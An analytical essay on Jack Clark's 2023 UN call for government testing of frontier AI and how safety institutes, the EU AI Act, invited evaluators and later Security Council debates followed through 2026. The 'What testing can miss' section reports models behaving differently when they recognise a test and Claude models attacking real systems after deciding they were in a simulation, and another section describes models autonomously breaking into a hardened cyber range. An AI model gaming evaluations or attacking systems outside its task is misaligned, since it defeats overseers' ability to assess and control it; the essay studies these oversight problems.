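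Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, said that talk of existential threats distracted from present harms, such as military AI, which she said was already being used to kill people. Clark's 2023 speech is open to a similar criticism, since he mentioned AI that beats fighter pilots in simulations only as a sign of progress.

Harrison Rolfes, an analyst at the financial data firm PitchBook, thought money mattered most. In Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic and OpenAI seek to shape how AI's controlled* (2026), an abridged version of the AP report, he says that the large companies can present themselves as the safest bet for investors and chipmakers, and so deprive smaller rivals of funds. He called this "a wall or a moat". It would work without any new law, so Amodei's exemptions for small companies do not address it. Anthropic told AP it had been calling for regulation for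 several years. This is true, and the UN speech is an example, but Anthropic could still profit from a position it has long held.

The charge fits the 2023 speech less well than it fits the company's later position. Clark asked governments to pay for tests and told them that companies like his had an unfair advantage over governments. He did not ask for licences, approvals or anything else that would have kept a competitor out of the market. Anthropic did stand to gain, because a company that sells itself as careful benefits when customers and governments start measuring care. That is a good reason for someone other than the companies to design the tests, but it isn't evidence that Clark was wrong about who builds AI, a claim anyone can check against Epoch's data.

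Anthropic has since become a much larger example of what he described. It was valued at $4.1 billion in July 2023 and, according to Kahn, at $965 billion in May 2026, about 235 times as much.

Events in June 2026 showed that a government could still overrule an AI company. On 12 June the United States ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, including those it employed, from Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, as Chen reported in *Anthropic is complying with a government order* (2026). The company disputed the reasoning but took both models offline, according to ABC News' *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026). The Commerce Department lifted the restrictions on 30 June, as Miller reported in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026). Clark had asked for a shared endeavour, but here one government made the decision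 for users everywhere. The British government afterwards began to study how much losing access to American models would harm the country.

Control inside the company is also concentrated. According to Fortune's account of the October 2026 share filing, a single share gives Anthropic's seven co-founders, including Clark, 50.1% of the vote on almost everything except the choice of most of the board. A trust chooses those directors, and its trustees cannot directly own the company's stock.

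## The call for testing, and what governments built

Clark argued that a government can enforce a rule about what AI systems may do only if it can find out what they do. In July 2023 there were no agreed tests for frontier systems, so officials depended on what the companies told them. If governments paid for better tests, they could check those statements and write enforceable rules.

According to the UN Security Council's record, Clark said that "any sensible approach to regulation" will start with the ability to evaluate a system. This holds for rules about a model's abilities or behaviour, but it is too strong as a claim about all regulation. A government can make companies report accidents, protect whistleblowers or pay for the damage they cause without measuring a model. SB 53, the California law that Anthropic later supported, largely works this way.

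### Where the proposal came from

Clark had made much the same proposal two years earlier with Jess Whittlestone, then a researcher at the University of Cambridge. In *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development*, published in August 2021, they argued that AI changes faster than governments can legislate. They wanted governments to build permanent systems for measuring what AI can do and how it affects society. They expected that without these systems, companies would release harmful products that officials had no means of dealing with, and the surprise would push governments into hurried, badly informed laws. They also expected companies to fill the gap by funding measurement schemes that suited their commercial interests.

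In their 2021 paper, Whittlestone and Clark asked for more than Clark did in his speech. They wanted governments to monitor AI systems in use, whereas he spoke to the Council almost entirely about testing the systems themselves. He came closest to the wider idea when he mentioned the "on-the-job testing" that people in critical roles go through.

Both of them also contributed to *Model evaluation for extreme risks*, which a group led by Toby Shevlane of Google DeepMind published in May 2023. The group distinguished tests of a model's capability to do something dangerous from tests of its tendency to do so, and warned that people might trust evaluations too much. Clark left the distinction and the warning out of his speech, and both matter to how well his proposal has worked.

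### The four policies Clark praised

Clark told the Council that European, Chinese, American and British plans all relied "in some form" on testing. This was accurate, but the plans relied on it in very different ways.

The European Union's AI Act was still a draft when Clark spoke. The European Commission's 2021 version required developers of high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, to test them before sale, but let most developers judge the results themselves. The European Parliament's version, adopted a month before the briefing, also covered foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind chatbots. It required developers to evaluate these models with the help of independent experts.

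China published its interim measures on generative AI five days before Clark spoke, and they took effect that August. They required a security assessment for publicly available services that could influence public opinion. They also required AI output to uphold "core socialist values", so a Chinese regulator could be checking for political obedience as well as safety, a possibility Clark did not mention.

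In January 2023, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) issued a risk management framework that advised organisations to test AI systems before deployment and regularly afterwards. The framework was voluntary and set no pass mark.

The British summit was still being planned. The UK government press release described it alongside a new Foundation Model Taskforce, which had an initial £100 million and would focus on safety research over the following months. That was a large sum for a government research team, but less than a tenth of what Anthropic alone had raised by then.

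Of the four, only the Chinese measures were finished, binding rules, and none set out a method for testing a frontier system. The four therefore support Clark's complaint about missing standards more than his optimism about governments' plans.

### The safety institutes

Britain turned its taskforce into the AI Safety Institute at the summit in November 2023. The United States announced its own institute the same week, inside NIST, and Japan, Singapore, Canada and South Korea later set up similar bodies. Clark's briefing didn't start this effort, since Britain had created the taskforce before he spoke. But the institutes are close to what he meant by state capacity, because they employ people who can test frontier systems themselves.

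The first two institutes later changed their names. In February 2025 Britain's became the AI Security Institute. The government said the institute would focus on serious risks with security implications, such as cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons, and not on bias or freedom of speech. Discrimination had been first on Clark's list of things nobody knew how to test for. In June 2025 the American institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, with instructions to look at national security risks, assess foreign AI systems and guard against burdensome regulation by other countries.

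Neither institute initially had the legal power to demand a model from a developer. In August 2024, the American institute signed voluntary agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to major new models before and after release. Such agreements let a government check a company's claims, but companies can withdraw from them, and those with something to hide have the least reason to sign.

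### Binding rules and invited evaluators

The EU went further with its AI Act, which became law in 2024 and requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them and to document attempts to make them misbehave. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. A code of practice, published in July 2025, explains how developers can comply. Signatories commit to using independent outside evaluators, unless the model is at least as safe as one already assessed or they have searched for a qualified evaluator without finding one. Signing is voluntary, and Meta refused, but the duty to evaluate applies whether or not a company signs. The Act set August 2026 as the date from which the Commission could fine developers of these models.

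In late 2026 two companies let outside evaluators work inside them. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators*, published on 15 October, announced that six people from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, had access similar to an employee's. In November OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire.

| Arrangement | Does the law require it? | Who controls access? | Who controls publication? |
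|---|---|---|---|
| Testing by the UK AI Security Institute | No | The developer, by agreement | The institute publishes its own reports |
| EU code of practice | The code is voluntary, but the Act's duty to evaluate is binding | The developer picks the outside evaluators | The developer reports to the EU's AI Office and publishes summaries where necessary |
| METR at Anthropic | No | Anthropic | METR, but Anthropic can require narrow redactions |
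| Four assessors at OpenAI | No | OpenAI, within an agreed scope for each | The assessors, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays |

Anthropic compared the METR staff to the examiners that regulators station inside large banks, but the comparison overstates METR's independence and authority. A bank examiner works for the state and has legal powers, and the bank cannot remove the examiner. METR's staff are there because Anthropic invited them. This is close to what Whittlestone and Clark feared in 2021, when they predicted that companies would supply the measurement that governments had failed to build.

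The invited evaluators may still know more than any government tester, because they can see internal records and ask staff what happened. An institute that receives a finished model can mostly just observe the model's behavior.

### A worked example: the Zero Energy test

On 1 December 2026, AISI published a result that shows how useful government tests can be and how carefully they must be interpreted. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* describes how two OpenAI models broke into a simulated company network. A cyber range is a set of computers built for practising attacks without harming anyone outside it. Designers of such exercises often plant a way in deliberately, but AISI had not done so, and it had hardened the network.

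Both models compromised the network without human help in every completed run, and both did original security research along the way. The median cost for GPT-6.2 Astra was $168. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, had never succeeded. No model had beaten even the institute's small, weakly defended network until April, when Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview did.

This is strong evidence about capability. A model cannot break into a hardened network by luck every time, and the earlier model's failures show that the task was hard enough to tell models apart. The price also matters, because people who could never afford to hire a skilled intruder can afford an attack that costs $168.

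The result is much weaker evidence about what would happen to a real company. Nobody was defending the network, whereas a real security team might notice an intruder and shut it out. A set-up mistake also gave the models more starting access than AISI had intended, which a real attacker would first have to obtain. AISI had switched off the safeguards too, so the test measured what the models could do for someone who had got past OpenAI's filters, not how hard it is to get past them. The testers had set the models the task, so the test also did not show whether they would attack a company unprompted.

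AISI concluded that the result supported the "Critical" rating that OpenAI had given both models for cyber risk. A government body had therefore checked a company's claim with its own test, which is almost exactly what Clark had asked for. But the rating is part of OpenAI's own safety framework, so the company decides how to act on it. The report also came out after OpenAI had released both models, so the test reduced the company's information advantage without giving the government any more say over the release.

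### What testing can miss

Clark's proposal doesn't fully address his warning about faults that appear only after release. Better tests will find more of these faults beforehand, but testers can try only a small share of the situations that millions of users will create. A successful attack during testing proves that a model can do something, but testers can't rule out a capability because their attacks failed, since they may have used the wrong method.

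Another problem with tests of behaviour is that a model may act differently when it recognises a test. In *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, the institute's October study of the Mythos 5 attack, newer Claude models attacked less often than Mythos 5 and more often said that they were being tested. Anthropic's training may have made them better behaved, but they may also have become better at spotting tests and more careful when they did. Either explanation would produce the same test results, though the models' behaviour outside the test would differ.

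A model that recognises a test does not always behave better. During the incidents earlier in 2026, Claude models wrote that they were in a simulation and went on to attack real systems. Believing that nothing is real can make a model more careful because it wants to score well, or less careful because it expects no real consequences, so a tester can't correct for that belief by simply assuming the worst.

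On 20 October 2026, METR published a review of Anthropic's risk report. Anthropic had argued that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low as of July. Misalignment means that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause such harm. It put less weight on Anthropic's safeguards and training, and it called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". METR was also not confident that its own methods would have detected a higher risk.

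The argument that models are safe because their abilities are limited gets weaker as models become more capable, and the Zero Energy result shows how quickly ability can change. METR's doubt about its own methods is just as serious a problem for Clark's argument that robust evaluations would let governments hold companies accountable. Three years after he made that argument, METR, one of the best-placed evaluators in the world, could not say with confidence whether its evaluations would reveal the problem it was looking for.

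The review does support Clark on access. Anthropic showed METR examples that it had left out of the published report, and these led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. METR also published its criticism, which is some evidence that an invited evaluator can stay independent.

The obvious way to deal with faults that appear after an AI system is released is to keep checking for them. Whittlestone and Clark proposed this in 2021, and by 2026 it was a common request at the Security Council.

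### The Council returns to the subject

The Council's later meetings on AI filled in some of what Clark had left vague. Two scientists, Yann LeCun and Fei-Fei Li, briefed the Council in December 2024, and Kariuki, Britain's deputy ambassador, thanked them in *AI presents significant opportunities to support international peace and security*. At the September 2025 debate, Yejin Choi of Stanford University complained that "a mere handful" of companies in a few countries built the most advanced models. Choi asked governments to pay for shared computing power, open data and tests that cover more languages and cultures, according to the United Nations' transcript, *Open debate of the Security Council*. These proposals gave a practical meaning to the "shared endeavour" that Clark had never defined.

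In the same debate, Yoshua Bengio, an AI scientist who led an international report on AI safety, discussed verification, which Clark had skipped. Bengio said that countries may not trust each other, so an agreement between them needs technology that lets each side verify what the other is doing. A British test of an American model helps Britain, but it will not reassure China unless China can check the result.

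By September 2026, heads of government were calling for testing. The President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), published on 21 September, carries the names of leaders or foreign ministers from 20 countries and of the president of the European Commission. It asks companies to adopt safety protocols that include "mandatory pre-deployment testing and independent evaluation", with enough access for the evaluators to judge the risks. It asks governments to coordinate common standards and share reports of serious incidents, and UN members to explore a new international institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI systems reach certain levels of capability.

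AFP's *Leaders push for global AI safeguards as UN week opens* (2026) described the declaration as a call for binding safety measures. The declaration itself is not binding and does not specify who would make the testing mandatory. The United Arab Emirates, which had warned the Council against overregulation in 2023, signed it. None of the Council's five permanent members, which include the two countries that build most frontier systems, was among the first signatories.

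Two days later the Council met again, at France's initiative. The briefers were Bengio, by then co-chair of the UN's scientific panel on AI, and three chief executives: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Clément Delangue of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Dario Amodei and Sam Altman to brief UN Security Council on AI* that organisers had also invited Chinese companies such as DeepSeek and Moonshot to make statements. Neither was among the four briefers.

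Amodei's requests were close to Clark's, but more international. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) reports that he proposed narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. He also wanted systems that would let states assess frontier models and verify each other's commitments. His third request was for global standards for testing models for misuse and loss of control. Altman asked for common standards for measuring capabilities and assessing risks, and said companies should not build systems without strong evidence that they can keep them safe. METR's review suggests how hard it would be for developers to provide that evidence.

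The heads of two leading companies were still asking for common standards in 2026, which suggests that the institutes and the EU code had not established them internationally. The companies would also benefit from helping to write the standards, so their request is open to the same suspicion of self-interest.

All four briefers wanted some way of reporting or disclosing AI incidents, which Clark had not mentioned. Bengio asked for a common definition of an incident and a shared reporting mechanism. Delangue, whose company had suffered a cyberattack involving an autonomous AI agent in July, suggested requiring companies to share full records of what their agents did. Incident reports can reveal problems that testing before release misses, because they do not depend on anyone having thought of the right test. Delangue was less convinced by the companies' warnings. He argued that fear should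 not drive decisions and that open-source tools would spread control more widely.

*UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Bengio also called for licensing frontier AI. Licensing would give test results the legal force that the Zero Energy result lacked, because a regulator could refuse to let a company proceed. It would also give the regulator a great deal of power and require tests good enough to justify its decisions.

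Ed Miliband, Britain's foreign secretary, sided with the executives. He told the Council they were saying that "it cannot be left to them to prevent disaster from befalling the world", which is close to what Clark had called his main takeaway in 2023. *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council* (Borenstein and Peltz, 2026) reports that Miliband promised to seek a single set of global standards when Britain took over the presidency of the G20, a group of major economies, in 2027. The plan still lacked detail two months later. When a member of parliament asked which aspects of AI security Britain would put first, the government replied on 27 November that it would share its priorities after the G20's Miami summit, according to UK Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence: National Security* (2026).

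The United States rejected the idea. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said that worries about control were no reason to pause AI or "constrain it with new global governance structure". He offered instead to share the technology's benefits with allies. The United States did not rule out smaller arrangements. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had just said that the United States and China were discussing a way to notify each other of AI incidents that could affect national security.

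According to Shang and Tan's report for Xinhua, *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对* (2026), Russia wanted each state to decide on its own controls, and any international dialogue to be between governments and proceed by consensus. China's ambassador, Fu Cong, called for solidarity and for equal attention to development and security. Given American opposition and Russia's demand for consensus, the Council was unlikely to agree on a common test.

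By October 2026, Clark was asking for more than tests. On 16 October he spoke in Bangkok at the annual meetings of the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank. AFP's *Anthropic Co-Founder Renews Call For Robust Regulation of Frontier AI* (2026) reports that he compared letting AI companies operate without robust legislation to letting a race car loose on the streets at night without brakes. He found it remarkable that "the toys I buy for my children are regulated more" than superintelligence. He said that President Trump opposed regulation but China did not.

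In 2023 Clark had compared AI to a worker whom an employer should assess. The comparison to a car and toys implies a much stronger demand, because the law can keep those products off the market. It also fits poorly with his earlier warning against policies that go beyond what can be measured. Nobody yet has a settled method for showing that a frontier system is safe, as inspectors do for checking toys for lead paint and loose parts.
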